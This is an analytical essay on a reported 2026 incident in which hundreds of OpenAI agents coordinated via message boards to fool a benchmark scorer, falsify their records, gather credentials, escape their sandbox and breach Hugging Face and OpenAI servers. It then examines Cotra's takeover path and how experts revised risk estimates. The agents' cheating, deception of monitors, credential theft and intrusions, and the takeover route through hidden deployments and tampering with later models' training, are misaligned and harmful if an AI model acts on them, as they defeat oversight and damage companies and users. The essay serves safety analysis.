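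Most of the agents that found the group had a task they couldn't do. OpenAI reports that none of its models had solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from those 198. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to take part. The 90% figure therefore describes agents that were stuck, had large reasoning budgets and were surrounded by others already cheating, so it doesn't measure the chance that an ordinary agent would attack a company.

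#### What the agents were after

OpenAI's first account, on 21 July, was that the models broke in to steal test solutions. iTnews' *Paranoid OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face to hide benchmark cheating* describes how that account changed in August. The investigators had AI readers classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and allowed each agent several motives:

| Motive in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
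|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or other agents' records | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The main motive for about 60 of the agents was to learn about the scorer, and for about 30 it was to find solutions or other agents' records. METR did not have time to check these labels closely, and the top two motives are hard to tell apart. If the labels are roughly right, the August account is more worrying than the July one, because these agents were trying to deceive the system that was supposed to judge them rather than copy answers, which is ordinary cheating.

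The figure of 66 for infrastructure and credentials may matter more for takeover risk. OpenAI found that some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began collecting access, information and credentials that might be useful to the group. Carlsmith's argument for taking takeover seriously rests on AI systems seeking power because power helps with almost any goal, and the agents' behaviour is a small, real example of something similar. But the agents' goal was still to pass a test, and neither report describes an agent that wanted lasting control of anything.

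#### Sacrifice for the group

Many agents ran experiments for the group that could ruin their own chance of passing. Some tried to take down the software they were supposed to attack, which would make their own task impossible if the experiment failed. Others set traps that would send information about the scorer to the board after their own runs had ended, when they could no longer benefit. Recruiters looked for agents whose budgets had nearly run out and sometimes put heavy pressure on them. One agent wrote that its "gut" was against throwing away its remaining budget, but then decided that fairness required it.

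Many of these volunteers had less to lose than it seems, because they had already seen the cheated answer and believed that the scorer would disqualify them for it. Even so, METR found little sign of agents benefiting from the group's work without contributing. These agents accepted the end of their own runs to help other copies, whereas arguments about AI risk often assume that AI systems will try to preserve themselves. Their behaviour is bad news for anyone who hoped that AI agents would find it hard to cooperate against their developers.

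#### Falsified records and attention to humans

The investigators found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, in which an agent made its record show a false command or output. All of these were small, obvious tests. Many agents tried to erase something already in their record, but the investigators saw none succeed.

The two reports seem to conflict here. OpenAI wrote that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see, but METR found false outputs in the transcripts OpenAI supplied. Both could be true if an agent's computer returned false output and the logs recorded that output accurately. The false output would still mislead a monitor that read only that part of the log, although the agent's preparations for faking it remained visible earlier in the transcript.

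The agents directed this tampering at the scorer rather than at people. They often reasoned about getting past automated security checks, but very rarely about hiding from humans. In the clearest cases of deceiving people, agents attached harmless-sounding descriptions to malicious files they submitted to Hugging Face. The agents' limited attention to people is mildly reassuring, because an AI system trying to take over would have to think about the people who might stop it. But nobody was trying to stop these agents for most of the attack, so they had little reason to think about people.

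No agent warned a human, though a search of all the transcripts found between three and six that considered it. Many knew that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned that it should continue because the task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. A few refused to take part, and one vetoed another agent's plan to email a researcher for access to data, telling the group that it considered this social engineering. The other agent obeyed. The agents had some ethical limits, but these rarely stopped them from hacking.

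### Safeguards

OpenAI ran the test without the filters that normally block dangerous hacking because it wanted to measure the models' full abilities. About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to persist and to work with other agents, and never meant to release. The other 5% were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use. The incident therefore can't be blamed entirely on one unusual prototype, although the prototype did most of the damage.

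After the incident, OpenAI tested how much its usual protections would have helped. It found that the software and standing instructions it uses in its products can make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym. It also concluded that its current system for monitoring chains of thought would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

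If these results hold up, they are good news, because they suggest that fairly simple measures can suppress the behaviour. But OpenAI had already improved its monitors' ability to detect exactly the kinds of behaviour seen in July, so their success on the July records is little evidence of how well they would detect new kinds. OpenAI also doesn't say which model the 100-fold figure comes from, and it had told the investigators that its own researchers could no longer use the main model.

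OpenAI calls the incident an outlier that resulted from a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents, but its own timeline makes the combination look less rare. Agents had been using an improvised message board since May, and by late June they had administrator access to the internal server that hosted it. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI described these earlier breaches at a security conference in August. On 27 June an alert led responders to the ExploitGym agents and their message board, but on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July, two days after staff discovered that agents had compromised the server.

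These decisions may matter as much to an estimate of takeover risk as anything the agents did. Forecasters who give a low estimate often assume that people will notice early signs of trouble and react. In this case, people noticed such signs at least three times before the attack, and each time they treated the problem as smaller than it was.

### The events of 19 July

The investigators' evidence ends on 13 July, when Hugging Face shut the agents out. Almost everything known about what happened next at OpenAI comes from the company itself. The agents had turned back to OpenAI's own networks, and on 19 July they broke out of the environment meant to contain them and reached the underlying machines.

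In a separate test run on the same day, agents built on a different internal model found keys and code that earlier agents had left behind. The agents used these to regain administrator access to the package server, and then took full control of a cluster of OpenAI's research machines. Their model came from the same family as Astra, OpenAI's next major model, but its later training was different.

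According to OpenAI's timeline, a monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03. More than two and a half hours later, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. Staff began stopping the test runs at 17:37 and afterwards removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created. OpenAI says these events did not contribute to the Hugging Face attack or affect customers' data.

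The 19 July events got much less attention than the Hugging Face attack, but they are arguably closer to the early stages of a takeover. In the usual scenario, AI agents gain control of the machines that run and train a company's models, and use them to run copies of themselves or to influence later models. The July agents gained some of the access this requires. There is no evidence that they tried to use it that way, and one of them was still completing a test task three minutes before the shutdown began.

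In the handover between models, the second group of agents did not have to repeat the first group's work, and OpenAI had not removed what the first group left behind. Shutting down one set of agents may therefore not undo what they have achieved. OpenAI hired outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to help with its response and validate its key findings, but the METR and Redwood investigation did not cover these events. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that the technical report includes essentially none of the models' reasoning in their own words. Readers therefore have a list of the actions on 19 July but very little evidence of motive.

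### Frequency, training and untested conditions

The investigators could not say how common this behaviour is. OpenAI had selected the transcripts they studied because the agents had used the message board, so the sample can't be used to calculate a general rate. The cases that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute disclosed that summer show that the problem isn't confined to one model or company. According to OpenAI, the British cases involved both its own models and a second developer's. Anthropic's cases went back to April, and in one of them a Claude model tried to access money without permission, as the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* notes. None of these cases involved hundreds of agents working together, the part of the July incident for which a base rate is most needed.

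The investigators' remit also didn't cover what in training caused the behaviour, but OpenAI offers a partial explanation. It reviewed a training run that contributed to the main model and found that agents increasingly probed systems they weren't supposed to touch. Some solved tasks that way and were rewarded, which made the behaviour more likely. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as sharing data, rose sharply. OpenAI thinks this grew out of training that deliberately taught models to work together.

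This explanation can support either a higher or a lower estimate of takeover risk. If OpenAI accidentally rewarded the behaviour, it can stop doing so, and the next model may behave better. But OpenAI spent weeks training a model to do something the company did not want, and understood this only after the model had attacked another company. How reassuring the explanation is depends on whether developers will catch the next such mistake sooner, and one case is too little evidence to tell.

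The hardest question to answer is what the agents would have done in other conditions. It is not known whether they would have stopped if a person had told them to, whether they would have attacked Hugging Face if their tasks had been possible, or whether they would have done something much worse if it had helped them pass. The obvious test is to run the same model again, changing one condition at a time. But OpenAI had stopped all use of the main model by 25 July, four days before it agreed to the investigation, and had encrypted it and stored it securely. That was a sensible precaution with a model that had just broken into two companies' systems, but it meant that METR could study only what the agents had already done.

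## The judgement that the incident was more than half way to a takeover

On 28 August 2026, Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, published a post about how close the agents had come to a takeover. This was not among the seven questions that OpenAI and the investigators had agreed on, and she said the post was her personal view, not that of her employer or fellow investigators. Cotra works at METR on how AI systems might escape human control, and she previously ran the technical AI safety programme at Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder.

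### The wording and the edit

In a widely quoted passage from the first version of *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra wrote that, compared with the reward hacks known six months earlier, the July attack feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She expected capabilities to keep advancing extremely fast over the next six months, and she was not sure that another warning shot would come before it was too late.

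Readers asked what could bring about a takeover that soon, and on 30 August Cotra expanded the passage. She explained that she meant a takeover in which agents first gain control of the AI company, and described how they might do it. She applied the six months only to that first step. She also changed her last line from doubting that people would get "another" warning shot in time to doubting that they would get "such a clear" one, which allows for less clear ones.

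Cotra's 50% describes how far the incident had gone from the reward hacks of early 2026 toward a takeover. It is not a probability, so someone can accept it and still think a takeover very unlikely. The word "feels" indicates that the figure is an impression, not a calculation like those engineers make of how close a reactor came to an accident.

Much of this was lost as the phrase spread. Platformer quoted it without the comparison to six months earlier, so its readers could not tell what starting point "half way" was measured from. *AI Warning Shot*, a post on the Motley Fool's forum for investors, said it meant that AI is half way to being able to take over financial, military and healthcare systems. That reading treats a judgement about one incident as a measure of what AI in general can do, although Cotra was mainly comparing what the agents were willing to do.

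### Five things Cotra had wrong

Cotra built the post around five things that surprised her in the agents' records.

| What Cotra had thought | What the records showed |
|---|---|
| A few agents had broken out separately, or one had started several helpers | About 1,200 separate agents had joined forces, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face |
| The "notes" between agents were summaries of their own work, or files they came across by chance | Agents ran several message boards, one of them with over 70,000 messages and files |
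| The agents wanted the answer keys | They already had a general way to cheat, and mostly wanted to learn how to fool the scorer |
| No expectation stated | Agents risked their own runs to help others |
| Agents did not make sophisticated attempts to cover up misbehaviour | Agents worked hard at falsifying their own records, and one technique succeeded |

The first three surprises corrected the false picture of this particular incident that she had formed from OpenAI's short July announcement and press reports. OpenAI revealed several key details in a talk at the Black Hat security conference, a week after the investigation began. Such surprises show how little outsiders knew about the incident in July.

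The agents set up several places to communicate, which makes the behaviour look less like a fluke. Five hours before the main message board appeared, they had set up another on the same software server using a different trick, but it never became popular. The investigators found two more boards on that server and at least two meeting places on the open internet. Because the agents found so many ways to communicate within a week, closing off one of them would probably not have stopped them.

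### How Cotra measures the jump

In the edited post, Cotra names the dimensions on which the agents had moved: scale, cooperation, the ambition and time horizon of their goals, and deceptiveness. She gave more detail in *Ajeya Cotra*, a Dwarkesh Podcast interview of 1 September 2026 with the host, Dwarkesh Patel.

A typical reward hack used to take minutes. An agent that had to write software would find the tests and edit them so that its code passed. The most ambitious cases in METR's risk report for February and March lasted a few hours. In one, a model accidentally crashed part of the service that supplied its tasks, then tried to hack into METR to get the service running again. The July agents kept their projects going for about five days, and Cotra thinks they were prepared to spend weeks.

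One of these projects illustrates what she means by ambition. Some agents rewrote the programs they were supposed to attack so that the impossible tasks became possible. They stored the altered copies where OpenAI's system might load them, then tried to crash the originals so that the system would load the copies instead. The investigators did not see any of them succeed. But according to OpenAI's timeline, agents running on a newer model found the earlier messages and succeeded in swapping in an altered copy on 19 July.

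The agents had a habit of gathering resources, such as better internet access, in case the group might need them. This worries Cotra more than a hack with one narrow purpose would.

She argues that the group's research would have made much less progress if individual agents had refused to take risks for it. But they were not always willing to take them. The agent that first thought of setting traps to learn about the scorer agreed to test a more complicated one, then backed out at the last minute. It reasoned that the group already had good evidence on the point and that the test might ruin its own run.

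All of these are propensities, but Cotra's forecast also depends on the growth in capability that she expects anyway. She thinks one more jump of this size in agents' propensities could lead them to try very hard to keep a hidden deployment running inside an AI company, and that by then they would probably be able to.

### From a hidden deployment to hard power

The July agents worked within limits that a rogue deployment would remove. OpenAI had started each one with a single task and a fixed budget, and the agents could not start others. Cotra thinks that if any agent had found an easy way to do so, it would have posted the method to the board. The group could then have launched a second set of agents, with monitoring switched off, solely to help the first set cheat.

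She expects this step to be feasible within six months, by about the end of February 2027. She said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that this is "quite likely" unless companies improve their security dramatically, and that it may be possible already. Patel pointed out that at Hugging Face the agents had built a fleet across 11 machines that restarted itself when someone deleted part of it. In a post that Platformer quotes, he asks why they could not have done the same at OpenAI, though he doubts that they did.

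Next, the hidden agents would have to survive. Cotra imagines between 100 and 10,000 of them, using a share of the company's computing power too small for anyone to notice. They would tamper with the security and monitoring tools that might expose them.

The agents would then recruit other models. Companies train new models every few weeks, and the agents could contact each one as it appeared and tell it how to join. With deeper access, they could alter the training data so that later models favoured the group from the start. Each new model would be better at hiding and enlarging the deployment.

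The group would gain control of the company through the staff's own decisions. Companies are increasingly handing their research and operations to AI, so agents loyal to the group would do much of the work. People might see mistakes and contradictions in that work without suspecting anything, because AI agents are often sloppy. In the last step, governments and armies would have come to depend on the company's systems, and the agents would use that dependence to seize hard power.

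Cotra focuses on this route because AI companies have the newest models and enormous computing power. She doesn't claim to know how long it would take. If progress is slow, people get more chances to notice, but the agents could also wait.

### Putting numbers on the path

Cotra gave no probabilities for these steps. The ones below are invented to show how such estimates combine. Each is the chance of a step happening if all the earlier steps have happened.

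| Step | Illustrative probability |
|---|---|
| Agents become able to set up a hidden deployment | 0.7 |
| They try hard to do it | 0.4 |
| It survives and brings in later models | 0.3 |
| It gains control of the company | 0.3 |
| It turns that control into hard power | 0.5 |

0.7 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.0126, or about 1.3%

The July incident bears most directly on the second number, the agents' motive. Someone who doubles that number to 0.8 because of the incident raises their estimate to 2.5%. Even complete certainty that agents would try raises it only to 3.2%, because the other steps would still have to happen. So a person can be badly shaken by what the agents wanted, agree that they were half way to a takeover, and still put the probability of this path at 2.5%.

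The incident may lead someone to revise more than one number. If they conclude from OpenAI's slow response that companies are worse at spotting trouble than they had thought, they might also raise the third number from 0.3 to 0.5. That would bring the result to 4.2%, more than three times the original figure.

Estimating each step separately can easily make these products wrong. Suppose AI companies are equally likely to be careless or careful. If they are careless, the third and fourth steps each have a 0.5 chance, and if they are careful, each has a 0.1 chance. Both steps then average 0.3, as in the table. But a deployment that gets past the third step is probably at a careless company, so the chance of the fourth step should be 0.43 rather than 0.3, which raises the total from 1.3% to 1.8%. Steps can also work against each other. Agents that make an early, clumsy attempt may frighten companies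 into better security, which makes the later steps harder.

The product also understates the total risk of takeover, because it covers a single attempt along a single path. Several companies will each train many models, and ten independent attempts, each with a 1.3% chance of success, would give a total risk of about 12%. Real attempts would not be independent, since companies copy one another's methods and learn from one another's accidents, so the true total would probably be lower. Cotra thinks agents might also take another route and set up deployments outside the company on computers they have hacked, perhaps using openly available models. People might also hand power to systems that turn out to have bad aims, without any hidden deployment.

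### Problems with measuring the distance

If the July incident covered more than half the distance to a takeover, a second jump of the same size should complete it. But in Cotra's account, the second jump produces agents that try to keep a hidden deployment going, which is only the start of the path. These claims are consistent if she is mainly measuring what agents are inclined to do, and if she expects growing capability and people's reliance on AI to provide most of what else a takeover requires. Someone who doubts that the later steps would follow so readily should put the July incident at much less than half way.

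"Another jump like this" can also mean different things. Suppose the first jump was from a ten-minute reward hack to the five-day project in July. Adding the same difference again gives a project of ten days, while multiplying by the same factor gives one of about ten years. For the number of agents working together, adding gives about 2,400 and multiplying gives about 1.4 million. Cotra doesn't say which she means, and she probably means neither, but the choice makes an enormous difference to how close the incident was to a takeover.

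The last steps also look harder than the first. For most of the July attack nobody was trying to stop the agents, whereas a group of agents trying to run a company would have to evade people who were looking for it. Governments could still intervene after the agents had a foothold, for instance by forcing the company to shut down its machines and rebuild them. The final step also requires armies to depend on AI far more than the July attack required anyone to. Cotra answers that the agents' abilities and people's dependence on them will both keep growing while a deployment stays hidden. That is a reasonable reply about abilities, but people can still choose to limit how far armies come to depend on AI.

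Cotra's choice of baseline makes the jump look somewhat larger than it was. She compares the typical reward hack of early 2026 with the most extreme incident of the summer. If she had started from the worst case she mentions from METR's earlier report, the change would be from one agent working for hours to hundreds working for days, which is still very large. Her comparison also relies on what the public knew at each date. OpenAI's agents were leaving one another messages in May, so part of the apparent leap in August was several months of developments becoming public at once. OpenAI's test conditions were also unusual, and February's models would have to be run under the same conditions to find out how much of the difference came from the models.

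### Whether the agents were only trying too hard

Some critics think talk of takeover misdescribes what went wrong. Haldar, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, calls the incident more a systems problem than an alignment problem, and would like accounts of it to read more like an air-crash report. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue," But Recent Developments Lead Increasingly-Concerned Researchers*, objects to "rogue" as a humanising label that hides more important issues. A sympathetic reading of the July records partly supports these critics, because OpenAI had trained the agents to persist, given many of them impossible tasks, and left a shared server within their reach.

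Cotra agrees that the agents' drives are alien to people. But she defends the language of goals using what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance. On this view, it makes sense to describe a system as wanting things if doing so helps predict what it will do. People talk this way about Microsoft without thinking it is an animal. The July agents wrote out goals, plans and backup plans, and it is hard to explain the attack briefly without mentioning them.

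Cotra also disputes a narrower version of the objection, that the agents behaved like criminals because their task was hacking. The investigators found no particular evidence for this, and impossible tasks seem to her a much better explanation. OpenAI described an agent that also broke out of its test environment to cheat, on a biology task where a tool it needed was missing or broken. But she concedes that hacking could have mattered, since nobody could rerun the model to check. If she is right about impossible tasks, the trigger for this behaviour is common, because developers often set tasks that turn out to be broken.

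Over-persistence could start an AI system down Cotra's path, and that matters more than the dispute over words. An agent that will do almost anything to pass a test has a reason to want unmonitored helpers, even if it has no wish to rule anybody. Over-persistence explains the later steps less well, because the July agents' aims were tied to a test that would end, and some of them gave up their own runs early. A group formed to cheat would have to become one that recruits new models for its own sake. Cotra suggests that this might happen through a kind of evolution, in which a hidden group passes on the ideas and habits that help it last. This is the least well supported part of her argument. Human groups are known to outlive their purpose, but the July records contain no example of a group of agents doing so.

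### Why a clearer warning may never come

Cotra told the Dwarkesh Podcast that what happened in July might be the clearest warning of loss of control that people ever get. The agents were skilled enough to do something extraordinary, yet they made almost no effort to hide it from humans. On 19 July, by her reading of OpenAI's report, they acted so conspicuously after gaining administrator access that security staff soon shut them down.

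She expects later agents to pay more attention to people, perhaps because companies will train them partly on human judgements. A group of agents that did far more damage might then stay inside one company, where no outside victim would raise the alarm. It might also corrupt the records investigators need. If models stop reasoning in English, investigators will have to ask another AI what happened and will have no independent way to check its answer.

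Cotra thinks the July agents ignored people mainly because of what they had read. They planned their cheating around a research paper on the test, and that paper described an automated scorer. She believes that if it had described human reviewers, the agents would have worked just as hard to fool people, and might have read staff messages to find out whether anyone had noticed what they were doing. The same models, after all, talk with the public and know a good deal about how people think.

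Other incidents that year support her. Moody recounts that the OpenAI agents on the German wiki copied an administrator's username, replacing one letter with an almost identical Cyrillic one. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, agents invented human identities and used them to manipulate people. The July agents' lack of interest in humans was therefore not a general feature of AI agents in 2026, and it gives forecasters little reassurance.

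But these cases also weaken her prediction. The agents tried to deceive people and people found out, though the wiki edits went undiscovered for months. Agents will probably go through a period of trying to hide and doing it badly. Someone who catches a group of them during that period will have a clearer warning than July's, because the records will show the intention to escape human control. Whether the public gets that warning depends on how long the period lasts and whether the companies that catch such agents tell anyone.

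## What other researchers and sceptics concluded

Cotra judged how far the July agents had come, but she gave no probability of takeover. Many other people commented on the incident, and some gave probabilities. Only a few had answered a similar question before July, so it is usually hard to tell how much the incident changed their estimates.

### From 3.38% to 17.42%

One writer on the Effective Altruism Forum published a p(doom) of 3.38% in 2025 and 17.42% after the incident, and showed the arithmetic both times. The incident directly accounts for very little of this fivefold rise.

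Liron Shapira, who runs a series of debates about AI doom, uses 11 claims to sort people's reasons for not expecting it. The estimate starts from these claims. Roughly speaking, doom requires all of them to be false, so the author gives each claim a probability and multiplies the chances that each is false.

Recent incidents led the author to revise two of these probabilities in opposite directions. The author now thinks it less likely that intelligent systems become morally good, because capable agents hacked into databases while admitting that it was wrong, though they call this fairly weak evidence. They think it more likely that people would spot a dangerous system and stop it, and now put that at 30%, because limited incidents had revealed the danger and companies and officials had paid attention. Together with some other changes, these revisions raised the product from 37.5% to 42.2%.

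The author also raised the estimated chance that people come close to doom but avoid it, from 7% to 15%, and lowered the chance of avoiding doom by a wide margin, from 55% to 43%. Most of the probability taken from the wide-margin outcome therefore went to narrow escapes, which are not part of p(doom).

The rest of the rise came from a change of method. In 2025 the author had cut the product by more than a factor of ten. They did so because earlier predictions of the end of the world had failed, because superforecasters gave much lower figures, and because AI developers and officials seemed unworried. In 2026 they kept only the adjustment for superforecasters, whose median of 0.88% they gave a weight of 60%:

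0.6 × 0.88% + 0.4 × 42.22% = 17.42%

The new method would have given 15.5% with the old product of 37.5%. A year of new evidence, including the July incident, therefore accounts for about 2 of the 14 points. Under the old method, the same evidence would have added less than one point.

The incident may have had a larger indirect effect. The author stopped treating the industry's silence as reassuring, partly because AI company employees had begun to speak out, and cites the open letter they signed in July.

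### Believing a risk and feeling it

*The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* says that its author used to put p(doom) at 5–15%, a number the author admits came from "emotional vibes", but it gives no new estimate. The author now thinks that things are heading for serious loss of control unless society responds, but that a change of course is probably more likely than not. Those views are consistent with any figure up to almost 50%.

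They had relied on AI models never really trying anything extreme, an assumption the July agents disproved, and on society reacting in time. They still expect a reaction, but they once pictured it taking five to ten years and now take seriously the possibility that people have between six months and two years. The author who arrived at 17.42% also expected people to react to warning shots, and counted this as good news. He or she and the others disagree mainly about whether the reaction will be fast enough.

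Part of this change looks like a gut feeling catching up with an existing belief, as Carlsmith describes. But the author, who already distrusted AI companies, was still amazed at how little OpenAI knew about its own agents. Learning this gave them a reason to raise their estimate, however they felt about it.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the hack the first security incident he had felt "viscerally", and said the company had paused training. *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* finds this reaction odd in someone who had read all the arguments about AI risk. Altman gave no probability, and the pause is evidence only that he took the incident seriously enough to accept a delay.

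### Patel and Greenblatt

Dwarkesh Patel's change of mind is unusually easy to follow because he recorded his objections before he knew the facts. In August he interviewed Ryan Greenblatt, who was partway through the investigation and could not talk about it. Patel doubted that an AI system would start an elaborate conspiracy to pass a test, that copies working on other tasks would join in, and that none of them would tell a human. By the end he accepted that reward hacking could become extremely destructive, but he still did not think a takeover was very likely.

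About two weeks later he read the reports and found that the agents had already done all three. He wrote that there would probably be more warning shots, but that this might be the last one he could personally understand. He gave no numerical estimate before or after, so we know the direction of his update but not its size.

The reports do not refute another of his objections. He had compared an AI agent to an employee who works loyally for a company but would not join a worldwide uprising, and he doubted that systems from different developers would work together. Nearly all the July agents were copies of one model at one company, so their cooperation is weak evidence on that point.

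Critics complained that Patel wrote about programs as if they were people. He replied that the real disagreement is whether smarter models with the same incentives could manipulate their successors' training, and whether this could continue once AI systems are improving themselves. The July agents did not try to manipulate training. An OpenAI researcher who posts as Roon told him that the machines the agents took over on 19 July were separate from the ones with access to the models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Patel deferred to him on the details, but objected that the public had no independent account of them.

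Before the incident, in *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast* with Shlegeris, Greenblatt put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI at 35%, with no deadline. He put the chance of any catastrophic outcome, including a power grab by people, at about 50%. In the August interview with Patel, he gave "maybe around 35 or 40%" for a takeover by 2040.

A takeover by 2040 can't be more likely than a takeover at any time, so his estimate may have risen slightly between these answers. If it had not changed, he would have to think that almost none of the risk comes after 2040. But he gave both figures in conversation, where a difference of a few points means little, and he gave the second before the investigation was finished.

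A prediction Greenblatt made in 2025 helps explain why his figure moved so little. He expected AI systems to misbehave less and less often, while the worst cases became more extreme. The Hugging Face attack fits that prediction. But he had not expected the recent increase in how often models misbehave, which he saw in OpenAI's published tests of GPT-5.6 Sol and in the cases from the UK AI Security Institute. These more ordinary incidents may therefore have been stronger evidence for him than the attack.

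After the investigation, Greenblatt wrote that his main lesson was that people have no good way to understand what large groups of agents are doing. He thinks this problem is growing faster than AI tools can help with it. He also listed ways in which this case was easier to investigate than future ones may be. For example, the agents reasoned in ordinary language, and he had no strong reason to think the models helping him were sabotaging the work.

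### People who had expected it

Scott Alexander's claim that the incident should surprise nobody has some support. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario he helped write, predicted that training AI systems to complete tasks would give them goals based on succeeding at those tasks. *The Hugging Face Incident* calls the July attack a perfect example of this. It also lists reasons to be less alarmed, including that a hacking test naturally suggests hacking.

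Alexander changed his estimate that month, in the opposite direction from most people, because he shared Kokotajlo's optimism about the open letter. He had expected the misbehaviour, but apparently not such a strong response to it.

Mowshowitz called the agents' behaviour "pretty obvious and predicted" in *More On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace* (2026), written before the August reports. He pointed to OpenAI's own documentation for GPT-5.6 Sol, published on 9 July, which describes the model finding login credentials and copying them to another machine without permission. An OpenAI employee said related incidents had been happening inside the company for some time. Other insiders told the *Financial Times* that staff were frightened but unsurprised.

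The writer Jon Stokes also thought almost everything in METR's findings was predictable, except perhaps the attempts to alter logs, but he was far less alarmed than Mowshowitz. If neither was surprised, neither had much reason to revise an estimate, and their disagreement is about what they already believed. Mowshowitz thinks that if ordinary training predictably produces this behaviour, more training will predictably produce worse. Someone who thinks developers can correct such faults as they appear can accept the same facts without being alarmed.

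In *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026), Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, argued that test scores and expert assessments had already shown that leading models could carry out such an attack. It treated the models' choice to do so as a separate and very important matter. On this view, the attack should barely change estimates of what models can do, but it may still change estimates of how likely they are to do it.

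### The dispute over extinction odds in September

The best-known numbers came out after Jacob Coxon's resignation, two months after the attack. Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press that Coxon had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, objected that he had not explained what people should do about the danger he described. That complaint is fair, but it isn't evidence about how likely extinction is.

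Evan Hubinger's estimate of over 10% within a decade was part of this exchange. According to The Rundown AI's *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message*, Hubinger said he considers today's models low risk and worries about future systems that repeatedly improve themselves. His figure is therefore an overall estimate of the risk, not a change in that estimate, and it mostly concerns systems that do not exist yet.

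Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, reports that Paul Christiano now sees a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term. The 22% chance of takeover he gave in 2023 had no deadline, so his new statement doesn't show that his overall estimate has risen. Suppose he still believes 22%, but used to place 2 of those percentage points within the next two years and now places 6 there. He would have good reason to warn people even though his overall estimate was unchanged.

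Second-hand figures are even harder to compare. In March 2023 Astral Codex Ten (2023) listed Christiano's estimate as 10–20%, while the breakdown he published that year gave figures from 20% to 46%, depending on the outcome. Anyone comparing the lowest of these figures with the highest would see what looks like a large update, though no incident had caused one.

Dario Amodei's statements are also about different things. Before the incident, Amodei (2026) wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that the world was "considerably closer to real danger" than in 2023, but said he did not mean to convey even a likelihood. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, reports that Amodei warned in September that AI could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. That warning is about what might become possible, so it can't be compared with the 25% chance he gave in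 2025 of things going very badly.

Geoffrey Hinton puts the risk at 10–20%, and Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* quotes him as saying that anyone who estimates these probabilities is "just giving you their gut feeling". His range is wide enough that if he had moved from 10% to 18% after July, as the hypothetical Ana did, he could have kept giving the same answer.

| Who | Before the incident | Afterwards | What the comparison supports |
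|---|---|---|---|
| Forum author | 3.38%, doom | 17.42%, doom | A large rise, mostly from a new method |
| Greenblatt | 35%, takeover, no deadline | 35–40%, takeover by 2040 | A small rise or none |
| Christiano | 22%, takeover, no deadline | "Meaningful risk" in the very near term | Perhaps a change in timing |
| Amodei | 25%, things go very badly | AI could take over the internet in 6–12 months | Nothing, since the outcomes differ |

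### The case that security failed

Many security specialists saw the incident as a failure of containment. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former contractor on OpenAI's safety systems, pointed out that sandboxes, the closed environments in which companies test software, are notoriously insecure. The sandbox in this incident let the agents reach a service for downloading packages, so it was never fully sealed. The economist Samuel Hammond said OpenAI could have read everything the model did as it happened, and called the lack of monitoring negligent. Hammond also distinguished an AI system that misbehaves, as in July, from a rogue one that has left its developer's servers and is trying to evade human control.

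SecureWorld's *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Exposes a Real AI Containment Gap* adds that a company's plans for containing its agents can be tested now, unlike a forecast of near-term extinction. That is a good reason for security staff to concentrate on containment, though it doesn't make extinction any less likely.

The containment view is more reassuring if a competent company could have contained these agents and could contain their successors. If so, the incident is mainly evidence about OpenAI. Mowshowitz replies that OpenAI had repeatedly repaired its sandboxes, but models kept finding new ways out. The OpenAI employee who described the earlier escapes said it was impossible to patch everything a creative AI can do.

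Even if poor containment was the whole problem, people whose estimates were low because they expected companies to be careful should raise them, since a leading company was not careful. People who already expected companies to be careless have learned much less from the incident.

Fortune (2026) agreed with critics that attention should stay on OpenAI's responsibility, but defended describing the agents in human terms because it helps ordinary readers understand what happened.

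Buck Shlegeris, Greenblatt's colleague at Redwood Research, criticised the claim, made by many worried people, that the incident proved current alignment techniques don't work. He suspected in July that OpenAI had not applied alignment training to some of the models involved, in which case the incident could not show that such training fails. He was also unsure whether the training would have helped, and warned that people who overclaimed might look foolish later. His objection limits how far the incident should change an estimate that depends on alignment training, but it does not affect the evidence about OpenAI's supervision.

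### Doubts about the step from hacking to catastrophe

Other sceptics doubt that misbehaving agents would lead to a catastrophe on the scale of extinction. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, uses a standard formula for risk:

risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability

Hazard is the probability of the dangerous event, exposure is the value of what could be lost, and vulnerability is how badly the event would damage it. Benthall argues that in many AI scenarios the immediate hazard is something other than the AI, such as an engineered virus or a nuclear weapon. Whether a virus could kill everyone is a question for biologists. If people can build such a virus, someone may eventually build it without AI, so the sensible response is to invest in public health.

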